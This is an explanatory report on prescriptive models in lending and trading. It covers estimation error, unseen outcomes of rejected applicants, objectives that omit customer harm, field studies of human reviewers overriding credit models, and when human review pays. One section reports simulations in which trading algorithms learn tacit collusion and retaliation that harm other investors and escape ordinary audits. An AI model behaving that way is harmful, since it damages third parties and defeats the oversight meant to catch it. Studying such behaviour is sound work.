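Errors in *b* don't cancel out, even when they are equally likely to make the lender too cautious or too generous, because choosing the highest estimated profit favors actions whose profit the lender has overestimated. Suppose the true *b* is 0.006, and the lender's estimate is equally likely to be 0.004 or 0.008. With the low estimate, the lender sets the limit at $10,600, expects a profit of $361 and earns $181. With the high estimate, it sets the limit at $5,300, expects $181 and earns $226. On average, it expects $271 and earns $203.

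When a trading firm tests a hundred execution settings on last year's prices and adopts the cheapest, part of that setting's advantage is luck that does not carry over to this year. Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimiser's curse, a name that *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler.

Bastani and colleagues found that the problem was widespread in research. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions published in *Management Science* over a decade, 53 used a predictive model to fill in the missing outcomes and then reported gains based on those estimates. To test this practice, the researchers simulated assigning refugees to cities under conditions where no assignment could beat a random one. The usual method still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%. Gains reported in published studies ranged from 22% to 75%. A team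 behind one of those studies has since produced estimates with a sounder method, so the gains may be real even though the original evidence did not establish them.

The winner's curse persisted despite the usual safeguards: accurate models, randomised historical data, flexible model types and separate data for choosing and evaluating a policy. One reason is that modern methods deliberately pull uncertain estimates towards zero where data are sparse, to make forecasts more stable. If a lender has few customers with large limits, the same technique could pull *b* towards zero, and the optimiser would then set limits too high.

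### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender doesn't find out whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records of 390,644 applications from 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. LendingClub issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 (16%) ended in default, and rejected the other 337,277 applicants. Without further assumptions, the default rate among all applicants could have been anything from 2%, if every rejected applicant had repaid, to 89%, if none had. An optimiser that considers lending to more people must rely on a guess about the rejected applicants.

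Lenders have long used methods called reject inference to estimate, from accepted applicants, how rejected ones would have behaved. A German bank accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, and 169 of those accepted defaulted. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) concludes that the bank's data cannot identify the bias that reject inference is meant to correct. The paper also cites recent work by Scarone and Baeza-Yates in which repeated retraining with such methods raised a model's accuracy but sharply reduced its recall, the share of actual cases that it catches. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) proposes using a different type of model from the one that makes lending decisions to estimate labels for rejected applicants, so that the lending model is less likely to amplify the labelling model's bias.

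Checks on refusals can easily become circular. In *AI-BAAM* (2025), researchers trained a scorecard on approved applications from small Malaysian businesses and applied it to 264 rejected ones. It rated 256 of them high risk and none low risk, which the researchers took as a sign that the refusals were not arbitrary. The result shows that the scorecard's ratings agree with the lender's decisions, but testing whether they are right would require repayment data from some of the 264, and no such data exist.

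Rejected trades are a little easier to assess, because traders can still watch the market after turning one down. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) does this for trades that an algorithm rejected on decentralised exchanges, which run as software on a blockchain. The paper separates what happened to the price from what the trade would have earned, which remains an estimate because a large purchase would itself have moved the price.

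### Decisions that change the next data

A lender's decisions also affect the data it uses to train or run its next model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a cycle in which a lender deploys a model, people respond to it, the model scores them, and the lender sees repayment only for those who pass the threshold. Each new model is therefore trained on a population that the previous one has filtered and influenced.

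A customer who owes $900 on a card with a $1,000 limit uses 90% of the available credit. If the lender raises the limit to $3,000, the customer uses 30%, although the debt has not changed. If the model treats low credit use as a sign of safety, the lender's own decision has made the customer look safer and may justify another increase. Similarly, a trading algorithm that buys when prices rise can push the price up with its own purchases and then buy more in response. A reviewer who sees only the latest inputs would find both decisions consistent with the data. To find the feedback loop, the reviewer needs a record of the system's earlier actions alongside the data that followed them.

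### What the objective leaves out

Suppose that in the credit-limit example each default also does the customer harm equivalent to 20% of the limit, through fees, stress and poorer access to credit, and that the lender counts this harm in full. With *b* at 0.004, the best limit falls from $10,600 to $7,500. The lender gives up $31 of its $361 expected profit, and the default risk drops from 8.3% to 7%. The optimiser would not have chosen the lower limit unless someone had added the customer's loss to the objective.

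American card companies often use machine learning to raise customers' credit limits without being asked, a practice that a growing number of countries prohibit (Bord, Kovacs and Moran, 2025). *Automated Credit Limit Increases and Consumer Welfare* examines to what extent these increases go to people with revolving debt, a balance carried from month to month. CardRates (2025) quotes Kovacs as saying that banks increasingly predict "which customers will borrow more if their limit is raised". Such customers can be profitable because they pay interest for a long time. Some of them also benefit from having credit in an emergency, so the paper models both the benefits and the costs of automatic increases.

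*Distribution-valued Causal Machine Learning* (2025) estimates how shoppers' spending changes as their credit limits rise from 0 to 20,000. It finds the largest increases at the upper end of the spending distribution and suggests that platforms could recommend higher-end products along with higher limits. This is good advice if the objective is sales, but taking into account whether shoppers can pay requires another objective or a constraint on affordability.

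Whether a model's actions count as better can depend on whose interests its objective covers. *From Rules to Rewards* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to set interest rates for Aave, a lending service that runs on a blockchain. The researchers judged the system on rate volatility, the prevention of bad debt and lenders' profits. In periods of stress, the variation in its rate changes rose by over 80%. The researchers count this as more responsive pricing of risk, but it might also make borrowers' interest costs harder to predict.

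### Trading algorithms that learn not to compete

When several algorithms learn in the same market, they can cause harm that is not part of any of their objectives. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which two trading algorithms are given the true value of an asset. In each period, both choose how much to buy or sell from 15 possible quantities. Other investors trade at random or in response to the price, which a dealer called the market maker sets after seeing the total orders. The asset then expires, each algorithm records its own profit, and a new period begins. The algorithms cannot communicate, and they remember only the previous period's price and asset value. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions, each until neither algorithm had changed its strategy for a million consecutive periods.

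The study compared the algorithms' profits with those of competing traders and those of a perfect cartel. Competing traders buy heavily when an asset is cheap, which pushes up the price and reduces their profits. A perfect cartel would trade less and keep the price favourable. In a market with little random trading, the algorithms' profits were on average about 10% above the competitive level, which is 75% of the way to the cartel level.

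To find out why, the researchers forced one algorithm to trade more aggressively for a single period. That algorithm gained and the other lost. In the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual, then largely returned to cautious trading. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. A suspicious price movement sets off a period of competition, which makes undercutting the other trader unprofitable. When the researchers removed the previous price from the algorithms' memory, the extra profit disappeared.

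In a market with a lot of random trading, neither algorithm reacted to a forced deviation, yet profits again stayed above the competitive level because of a flaw in learning. When a large trade lost money through bad luck, the algorithm valued large trades so low that it rarely tried them again, so the estimate was never corrected. When a large trade did well through good luck, the algorithm repeated it until the estimate fell to a realistic level. Both algorithms therefore became too cautious, which raised the profits of both. This is another case of missing outcomes, but here they are missing because of the algorithm's own choices.

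In both kinds of market, when there was more collusion, liquidity was lower (trades moved the price more) and prices reflected less information about the asset's value.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues rule out any agreement, communication or intent. The distinction matters for whether anyone has broken the law, but it does not change other investors' losses. Dou and colleagues agree that existing antitrust enforcement focuses on communication and intent. They also accept that the flaw in learning would not count as collusion under the definition used in some earlier research.

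It is less clear whether real algorithms would reach the same result. The sessions in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one decision per second of an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day, that is between about two and a half years and more than 6,000 years. In a discussion of the paper, Yang (2025) asked whether firms really train for that long, whether they have enough observations, and how the results would hold up when market conditions vary. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds often train their software in simulated markets first. That shortens the training, but a firm's simulator would not normally contain its rivals' actual algorithms. The study is a working paper, which Dou and colleagues list as under revision for the *American Economic Review*.

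Other simulations make it less likely that the result is specific to one model. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) lists similar findings for price competition, auctions and dealer markets, and *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that language models acting as sellers in simulated auctions colluded more when they could talk to each other. These experiments show that learning algorithms can stop competing, but not how often they do so in real markets.

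A manager at one of the two firms would probably notice nothing wrong. The algorithm would place moderate orders and make steady profits, and it would look even better in a trial against a more competitive version. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) suggests using tests like the forced deviation to find out what sustains high profits among algorithms that execute large orders. Such a test can reveal retaliation, but it would miss the flaw in learning, which produces no reaction. In a real market, the competitive profit is also unknown, so it can't be used for comparison. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* points out that audits after the event can detect collusion but do not prevent it. Whoever runs the market can apply some remedies. For example, changing the pricing rule disrupted collusion in simulated advertising auctions.

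### What people should inspect

An underwriter who approves credit limits one at a time can catch a misread income but not a wrong value of *b*. People who oversee a prescriptive model therefore need to examine the parts it uses to make every decision.

To check the objective, they can ask who gains and loses from each action and whose losses the formula counts. They can then change a weight, as with the customer's 20% loss above, and see how much the decisions change. If a small change in a disputed weight changes thousands of limits, senior managers should choose the weight, rather than whoever wrote the code.

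Restricting the model's range of actions protects the lender against undetected errors. Suppose the lender in the example caps credit limits at $6,000. If its estimate of *b* is right, the cap reduces expected profit per customer from $361 to $293. If the true *b* is 0.008, the cap raises it from zero to $178. The cap therefore either costs $68 or gains $178, so it is worth having if the chance of such an error exceeds about 28%. A sensible starting range is one where the lender has plenty of data. Reviewers should also check how many decisions sit exactly at the cap. If the model gives most customers $6,000, the people who chose the cap are in effect setting the limits. In trading, the corresponding constraints are bounds on the size, price and speed of orders.

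To extend the range, the lender needs a controlled trial. It could pick 400 customers at random and give them the $10,600 limit. The estimated *b* predicts 33 defaults among them and the true *b* predicts 50, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The trial would cost the lender about $72,000 in lost profit compared with the best limit, while giving the same limit to 100,000 customers would cost about $18 million. The 17 additional defaults would also harm people, so the lender should raise limits in smaller steps and leave out customers who clearly could not afford the debt.

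Randomised data can also test a model that the lender has not yet used. Suppose the lender tosses a coin to give each of 2,000 customers a limit of $3,000 or $6,000. About half of the customers will happen to have the limit that the new model would have chosen. Their average profit is a fair estimate of what the model would earn, and the lender doesn't have to guess at missing outcomes. Bastani and colleagues call a general form of this method, inverse probability weighting, the gold standard for data from randomised trials. However, the method needs many customers, because with 20 possible limits, only about 100 of the 2,000 would match.

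### Is a formula easier to audit than a committee?

Supporters of prescriptive models can reply that human discretion is even harder to inspect. The Venezuelan bank Venezolano de Crédito traditionally set card limits by committee. *Automating Credit Card Limit Adjustments Using Machine Learning* (2025) proposes replacing these decisions with a model, partly to avoid biased judgement. The model takes into account the cost of each kind of mistake, so someone has to write down how bad it is to wrongly raise a limit compared with wrongly refusing an increase. A director or regulator can dispute that number, whereas a committee may never state one, and its members may each have a different one in mind.

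A model is also easier to test than a committee, which can't decide the same cases again without remembering the first time. An auditor can rerun the model on last year's customers with a different objective, or change one customer's address and see whether the credit limit changes. The reply is right on these points, and they are a good reason to prefer a written objective to unrecorded discretion.

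The objective shows what the lender wants, but not much about what the model will do. The versions of the credit-limit model with *b* at 0.004 and 0.008 have the same objective, yet one sets a limit twice as high as the other. In the trading simulations, each algorithm's objective was its own profit, with no term for the other trader. Each complete strategy was a table of 46,500 estimated values, one for each combination of market conditions and trade size, and no single entry would have shown an auditor that the two algorithms had stopped competing. The researchers found this out by forcing a deviation and watching what happened next. A written objective makes an audit easier if the auditor can experiment with the model, but an auditor who is only allowed to read the formula could learn less from it than from questioning the committee for an hour.

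## Do human reviewers improve automated credit decisions?

Human reviewers have improved automated credit decisions mainly when they knew something about the borrower that the model did not. They have made decisions worse when they had an incentive to approve loans, were tired, or overruled the model on data it handles better than people do. The average gain in field studies is small, and those studies cover only a few lenders.

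To test whether reviewers improve automated credit decisions, a study needs to compare the model alone with the same model plus a person who can change its decisions. Showing that people decide better with a model than without one isn't enough, because a reviewer who accepted every recommendation unread would also do better with a good model, without improving on its decisions.

### Underwriters against software

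When a top-ten car lender introduced automated underwriting, it randomly assigned applications to the software or its human underwriters. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) compared the results for 140,000 applications. The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit and defaulted 6.8% less often, even though they carried higher interest rates. *Management Science* published the study in 2025, but the experiment dates from 2020 or earlier, so it tested an older generation of lending software.

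Jansen and colleagues found that underwriters and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters' results fell considerably while the software's stayed fairly stable. This weakens the case for letting software decide the easy cases and sending the hard ones to people. Software seems to cope better with cases that are hard because they involve many interacting figures. But when the file leaves something out, such as why a borrower missed three payments, a person can find out by asking.

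The underwriters fell further behind the algorithm near the cut-offs where their own interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. Indarte's (2021) discussion of *Rise of the Machines* described these as the points where strategic manipulation brought the largest gains. For example, an underwriter can offer too low a rate to win a customer from a rival lender.

Liu compared loan officers with a machine-learning model on more than 30,000 loans that a large Chinese lender made to small businesses between 2011 and 2015. The model did better, according to a summary in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The officers used less hard information (recorded data such as income and spending) than the model and gave too much weight to the most striking pieces. They could also phone borrowers for soft information that is hard to put into a database, such as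 an impression of the owner's honesty.

Neither study had a person review a machine's recommendation. Their results still give a lender good reason to doubt that a reviewer who rereads the same data will improve on the model, but they don't show what a reviewer with additional information could do.

### Letting lenders adjust a score

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested that possibility with 428 trade creditors, firms that supply goods and let business customers pay later. These creditors had nearly 500,000 customers in total. All the creditors subscribed to Credit2B, a platform whose neural network estimates whether a customer will pay on time. The network gives each customer a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit line.

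On 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders received a slider for raising or lowering the recommended credit line, with instructions to use it if they had private information about the customer. The other half continued to see only the recommendation. The researchers compared how the two groups' portfolios changed over the next two months.

Lenders with the slider departed further from the model but did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a few large increases. The share of their loans that became overdue fell 13% more than in the other group, and their customers' average credit score, measured by a separate agency, rose two to three points more.

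Almost all of this improvement came from private companies without social media accounts. The model did as well without the extra discretion on public companies and on private ones active online. The lenders' notes suggest what they knew about the obscure firms. For example, one customer promised to pay eventually because the supplier had been "cool enough to give us 45 day terms from the get-go".

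The extra discretion worsened payment performance among customers that several suppliers were competing for. New orders grew 68% more in the group with the slider, so these lenders may have accepted the risk on purpose. The order figures cover each lender as a whole, so it is unclear whether the riskier customers placed those orders. If they did, a reviewer who made a mistake in the credit department's view may have been doing what the sales department wanted.

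Lenders without the slider could also depart from the model's recommendations. Before the experiment, the amounts lenders had outstanding differed from the recommended lines by 62% on average, so the study compares more discretion with less. The study counted a loan as in default once it was up to 30 days late, a much milder problem than a loss. Costello and colleagues did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare, although they based the groups on earlier theory and checked them with a separate statistical method. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

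### Loan officers with the final say

A study by Chen and colleagues, a draft from April 2026, is the closest to a replication on ordinary business loans. It concerns a lender in Zhejiang, China, that relied on human experts until 2020, used only software from 2021 to mid-2023, and then brought people back. It did so partly because a 24% cap on interest rates limited how much more the software could charge risky borrowers.

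The lender's prescriptive model uses over 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve a loan, and its amount, interest rate and term, with the aim of maximising expected profit. It uses methods such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The lender then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the decision. The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

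| Average per loan | Model's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit line | CNY 126,947 | CNY 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | CNY 12,109 (estimated) | CNY 13,153 |

The officers therefore approved 27% more credit, and the lender earned about 9% more profit. Their changes raised profit as a share of the amount borrowed by an average of 0.209 percentage points, with a standard deviation of about six percentage points. On 43% of the loans, the changes reduced profit.

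Nobody can observe what each loan would have earned on the model's terms, so the researchers assumed that the borrower would have been just as likely to default. If the model's smaller credit lines would have prevented some defaults, the model would have earned more than the table shows, though its higher interest rates could have had the opposite effect. The average gain is small enough for this assumption to matter. The results on differences between officers' decisions depend less on it, and they held up when the researchers looked only at loans that were unlikely to default.

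Officers added more value when their notes contained soft information, such as that the borrower's family would help with repayments or that there was an innocent explanation for a lawsuit. Each sign of soft information was associated with roughly 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points more profit. Conflicts of interest were associated with a loss of 0.6 to 1.0 points, several times the average gain. The researchers inferred these conflicts from circumstances, such as an officer and a borrower coming from the same town, or an officer having approved fewer loans than colleagues.

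Signs of distrust or tiredness were associated with losses of 0.2 to 1.5 points. Officers did worse at the busiest hours, on working days around national holidays, and when they asked borrowers for data that the model had already processed. One officer said that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model". These are correlations, and an officer who writes longer notes may simply be more careful.

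In July 2024 the lender began to judge officers on the quality of their loans as well as the number. After that, soft information added more value and conflicts of interest did less harm, but distrust of the model and fatigue did more harm. The researchers suggest that the new policy may have unintentionally worsened both distrust and fatigue. One possible reason is that officers who are held responsible for defaults have more reason to second-guess the model.

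Profit is also an incomplete measure of a good decision. Few borrowers in the sample failed to repay the principal, partly because the lender pursues late payers hard. Its collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates to apply social pressure. A larger loan that leads to such pressure can still count as a successful override.

### Disagreeing in the right cases

If a model is right about 90% of applicants, a reviewer who overrides 50 of 1,000 decisions at random will on average correct five errors and add 45. To improve on the model, reviewers therefore have to disagree selectively. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) tested what helps them do this in a field experiment. They varied how much information loan evaluators received about each applicant and whether the evaluators could see the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together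 made better decisions than either did alone.

Lu told ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gain came from a fairly small number of cases. The algorithm was already very accurate, and evaluators made decisions worse when they disagreed with it too often. The useful overrides were concentrated in cases where the factors the algorithm highlighted seemed inconsistent. For example, it might rate an applicant as risky but list a steady income and a clean repayment record among its main reasons. Seeing the reasons barely changed how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but it made their overrides more accurate.

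The collaboration mainly reduced wrongful refusals and did not significantly increase bad loans. Lenders normally cannot observe whether refused applicants would have repaid, and ASU News does not explain how the researchers learned this. The article's reference number dates from 2022, so the algorithm is probably older than current language models.

Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, report on a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators made the best decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations, a combination that also reduced gender bias. The two articles share two authors and both vary the amount of information and the use of explanations, so they may not be independent evidence.

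### Whether reviewers can correct a biased model

The most complete test with bank employees comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The study began in February 2023 with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany. In the lending part, each received a loan worth about €4.30, which tripled in value, and then chose how much to repay.

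The researchers used the results to train random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to pick out the best payers. A "generic" model used six characteristics, including gender and nationality. A "fair" model left those two out, and its measured accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 91.7% for the generic model. The researchers did not keep separate data for a final test, so both figures may be too high.

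That summer, 1,411 professionals, 705 from banking and the rest from human resources, chose one applicant from each of 12 successive pairs. The bankers' pay depended on what the chosen applicant had repaid. About a third worked without a model, a third saw the fair model's grades and a third saw the generic model's. The grades came with explanations of how each characteristic had affected them. The researchers told the last group that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

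On average, the professionals who worked alone favoured women and Germans. The generic model strongly favoured men, and the professionals who used it discriminated against women and Italians. With the fair model, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias did not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, and their stated preferences influenced their choices just as much with either model as without one.

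The reviewers did not follow the models closely. Even when a model rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the model's advice. The generic model still changed the direction of the gender bias, so reviewers as a group can pass on a model's bias even when each of them often rejects its advice.

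The stakes were tiny, and the estimates of discrimination pool bankers with recruiters. The researchers deliberately showed the professionals the same characteristics that the model used, and no one could call an applicant or ask for a document. The experiment could therefore reveal reviewers' prejudices but not the value of private information.

In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), concludes that existing policies are often based on the false assumption that human oversight will counteract a biased AI.

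### Too little trust and too much

Gaudeul and colleagues interpreted the low rate of agreement as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it would give better results. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues popularised the term in 2015 with experiments in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, although it still outperformed them. Algorithm aversion may also explain why the Chinese loan officers asked borrowers for data that the model had already processed.

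Other experiments found the opposite, automation bias. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have less reason to stay attentive when the AI is better, so a very good AI can lead to worse joint decisions than a mediocre one. He tested this on 181 professional recruiters who reviewed 44 résumés. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and judged the applicants less accurately. Recruitment differs from lending, but credit officers who rarely find a mistake have the same reason to pay less attention.

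Even people who make the decision themselves may weigh risk differently after seeing a score. In an experiment published in 2021, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to make decisions in a simulated government loan programme. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk estimates became more cautious about risk in general, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. An override rate would not measure this effect, because the participants had no automated decision to override.

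Explanations do not reliably solve the problem. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants first judged loan applications alone and then with an AI's advice. Some could look up explanations on a dashboard, and others could ask an assistant about them. Both groups relied on the AI too much, and the over-reliance was greater when the assistant used a large language model. Laboratory studies of loan decisions often use public datasets, such as the 614 loan requests in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025). Participants in these studies, like the European professionals, can't contact applicants.

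### People and AI in other fields

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall was concentrated in tasks that required a decision, and people working with AI did better in tasks that involved creating content, such as text.

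Combining people with AI usually produced better results than either alone when people were better at the task, but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. Adding human reviewers may therefore make lending decisions worse, because software beat people at judging loans from recorded data in the direct comparisons above.

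The field studies of lending that found an average gain mostly differ from such experiments in that the reviewer had information the model lacked. The trade creditors dealt with their customers regularly, and the Chinese loan officers interviewed each applicant. Research on radiologists gives some support to the idea that this extra information explains the gain. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that an AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information did.

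The experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that human reviewers do not always need new facts about the applicant to improve credit decisions, because its evaluators also gained from noticing contradictions in the algorithm's reasoning. That advantage could shrink as models improve.

### The case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or recommend such oversight. He argued that people cannot do what these policies ask, because they cannot reliably judge an algorithm's accuracy and tend to override it at the wrong times. From this he concluded that the policies do harm as well as failing to help. They give agencies a reason to adopt flawed algorithms, since a person will supposedly catch the mistakes, and they shift the blame for those mistakes from those who chose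 the algorithm to the employee who approved its output.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public or its representatives could then review the plan and reject it.

Green wrote about government, but his argument applies to lenders too. A bank that knows its model treats some self-employed applicants badly could fix the model, or it could add an underwriter and say that its decisions are subject to human judgement. If the underwriter has ten minutes per file and no access to tax records, adding one changes little for the applicants and makes the bank harder to criticise. The European experiment supports Green's argument, since the professionals knew that the generic model could discriminate and still passed on its bias.

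Defenders of human review can reply that much of the evidence comes from people who had little training, no extra information, and no choice about which cases to examine. The trade creditors had all the advantages these participants lacked, and their results improved. HIIG, a German research institute, argues from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. The study with the Chinese lender suggests this claim is too general. A reviewer can sometimes resolve an ambiguous case by asking a question, but ambiguity also leaves more room to favour someone from the same town.

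The reply is persuasive about accuracy in particular settings, but it does not answer Green's objection about legitimacy. A lender whose reviewers have no contact with borrowers cannot use the trade creditors' results to justify its own review process. It would need to compare its own decisions with and without the reviewers, much as Costello and colleagues did. If the reviewers did not improve its decisions, Green's argument would apply in full, because the lender would be claiming a safeguard it had tested and found ineffective.

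### What field studies have not tested

As of October 2026, no published field experiment appears to have studied credit officers who review a language model's work. The field studies above all concern models that produce scores, decisions or loan terms from structured data, and none tested a tool that writes credit proposals. The bank with the "AI Approver Assistant" did not report whether its approvers made better loans.

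There is also little field evidence on whether human review reduces discrimination in lending. The microloan experiment in Asia found less gender bias, but there seems to be no comparable field experiment on race or nationality, or at banks in Europe. No one has published a randomised study of the reviews that follow a refused applicant's complaint. In those reviews, the reviewer has new information from the applicant but may be reluctant to contradict a colleague.

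Field experiments are uncommon in this area. Only eight of the 39 papers in a *Management Science* special issue on people and algorithms used one, according to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*. The existing studies also cover short periods. The trade-credit experiment followed payments for two months, and the Chinese study covers loans from a single year. Neither could show whether officers gradually lose the ability to assess a borrower without the model, or whether their overrides would still help in a recession, when both the model's data and the officers' experience could be out of date.

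## How should a lender organise human review so that it changes outcomes?

A lender gets the most out of human review by sending reviewers the files where its software is most often wrong, and by giving them the documents, time and authority to act on what they find. Even careful reviewers sometimes overturn a correct decision, so if the software has already decided almost all the files they review correctly, their mistakes can outnumber their corrections.

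### The break-even rule

Suppose a lender's software decides 4,000 applications a day, and underwriters review 320 of these decisions before they take effect. Let *p* be the share of the 320 decisions that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong decisions that the reviewers correct, and *f* the share of right decisions that they wrongly overturn. A decision is wrong in this sense if the lender would have decided otherwise with the correct facts. Per file, the reviewers remove *p* × *d* errors and add (1 − *p*) × *f*, so review reduces the number of errors only if

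*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *f*.

Review reduces the total number of errors only if *p* > *f* / (*d* + *f*), where *p* is the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong, *d* is the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and *f* is the share of right decisions that they overturn. Suppose hypothetical reviewers check 320 files on an average day, correcting 60% of wrong decisions and overturning 4% of right ones. They reduce errors only if more than 6.25% of the decisions they review are wrong. If *p* is 5%, they correct 9.6 of the 16 wrong decisions but overturn 12.2 of the 304 right ones, so the lender ends up with more errors than before. If better selection of files raises *p* to 20%, the same reviewers correct 38.4 errors and create 10.2.

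The profit formula used earlier for credit lines gives a £5,000 loan an expected profit of £300 if the applicant's risk of default is 5%, and an expected loss of £700 if it is 30%. Wrongly refusing the first applicant therefore costs the lender £300, and wrongly approving the second costs £700. The lender employs four reviewers at £250 a day each, or about £3 a file. The last two columns below are net of their pay.

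| Wrong decisions among reviewed files | Errors corrected | Errors created | Daily gain if all 320 were refusals | Daily gain if all 320 were approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.6 | 12.2 | −£6,600 | £2,100 |
| 20% | 38.4 | 10.2 | £3,400 | £22,800 |

At 5%, reviewing approvals increases the number of errors but is still profitable, because correcting a wrongful approval saves the lender more than a wrongful refusal costs it. The break-even share is about 3.5% for approvals and 15% for refusals, so a lender that considers only its own profit will tend to review approvals and leave refusals to the software. If it also counted £500 of harm to each wrongly refused applicant, such as the extra cost of borrowing elsewhere, the break-even share for refusals would fall to about 6%.

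*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for a single item, such as the income on a payslip. If *q* is the probability that the software read the item correctly, *L* the loss from an error, *c* the cost of review and *r* the chance that the item is still wrong after review, then review reduces the expected loss only if *q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*. With a loss of £100, a review cost of £1 and a 2% chance that the item is still wrong after review, the lender should check incomes that the software is less than 97% likely to have read correctly. If the loss from an error were only £1, the lender should not check any.

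That rule treats *r* as fixed, but in the lending example *r* depends on which files the reviewers get. The share of reviewed decisions that are wrong after review is *p* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*, which is 5.8% when *p* is 5% and 11.2% when *p* is 20%. A lender that measures only this share could wrongly conclude that better selection of files had made its reviewers worse.

### Choosing the files

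Many lenders refer applicants close to the cut-off for human review, because a small error in the estimate could change the decision. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) shows why this works when both kinds of error are equally serious. A file with a score of 0.5 is equally likely to belong to either class, so the software is most likely to be wrong about it. But in the profit formula, a loan to an applicant with a 12.5% risk of default has an expected profit of zero, so the lender can expect the same profit whether it approves or declines. Reviewing that applicant is worth paying for only if the underwriter can learn something that moves the estimate well away from 12.5%.

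*Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) uses the costs of errors and of review to decide which cases a human should review, in a medical setting and on the assumption that reviewers make no mistakes. With the lender's error costs and a 15-minute review costing £9, this method would refer every applicant whose probability of being someone the lender ought to refuse is between about 1% and 97%. If reviewers correct 60% of errors and overturn 4% of right decisions, the range narrows to between 5% and 82%. The lender can expect to lose at most £210 on any file by leaving it to the software, so a review costing that much would not be worthwhile even with perfect reviewers.

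A lender can also refer files to a human reviewer when the model's estimate is unreliable. Two applicants may both have an estimated risk of 6%, one based on thousands of similar borrowers and the other on twelve. If the plausible range for the second runs from 2% to 15%, the true risk could be low enough to approve or high enough to refuse. Software does not refer such a file unless someone has programmed it to. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, rejects the common assumption that systems will hand unusual cases to a person, because even a system that detects high uncertainty may go on deciding.

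A model can be confident but wrong about data unlike anything in its training data, such as a new form of payslip, so unusual files need a separate review rule. *PairAudit* (2026) tested such a rule on records of computer attacks, including kinds missing from the training data. For the same number of reviews, its method corrected more errors than the ordinary ranking, averaging 328 rather than 225 in one dataset and 1,887 rather than 1,098 in another. The whole gain came from unfamiliar attacks. The method did slightly worse on familiar ones, so a lender that adopted such a rule would probably still need its other review rules.

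A lender should consider the possible harm as well as the chance of error when deciding which files an underwriter reviews first. A file with a 4% chance of a £7,000 mistake has an expected cost of £280, twice that of a file with a 20% chance of a £700 mistake, so it should be reviewed sooner.

Applicants can also ask for a review. Someone who encloses a payslip and points out that the lender misread it gives the reviewer the fact that the software lacked. However, requests reveal only some wrongful refusals, because some applicants go elsewhere instead, and almost no wrongful approvals, because people seldom complain about being approved for a loan they will struggle to repay. The law may also entitle an applicant to a review even when it is unlikely to find an error.

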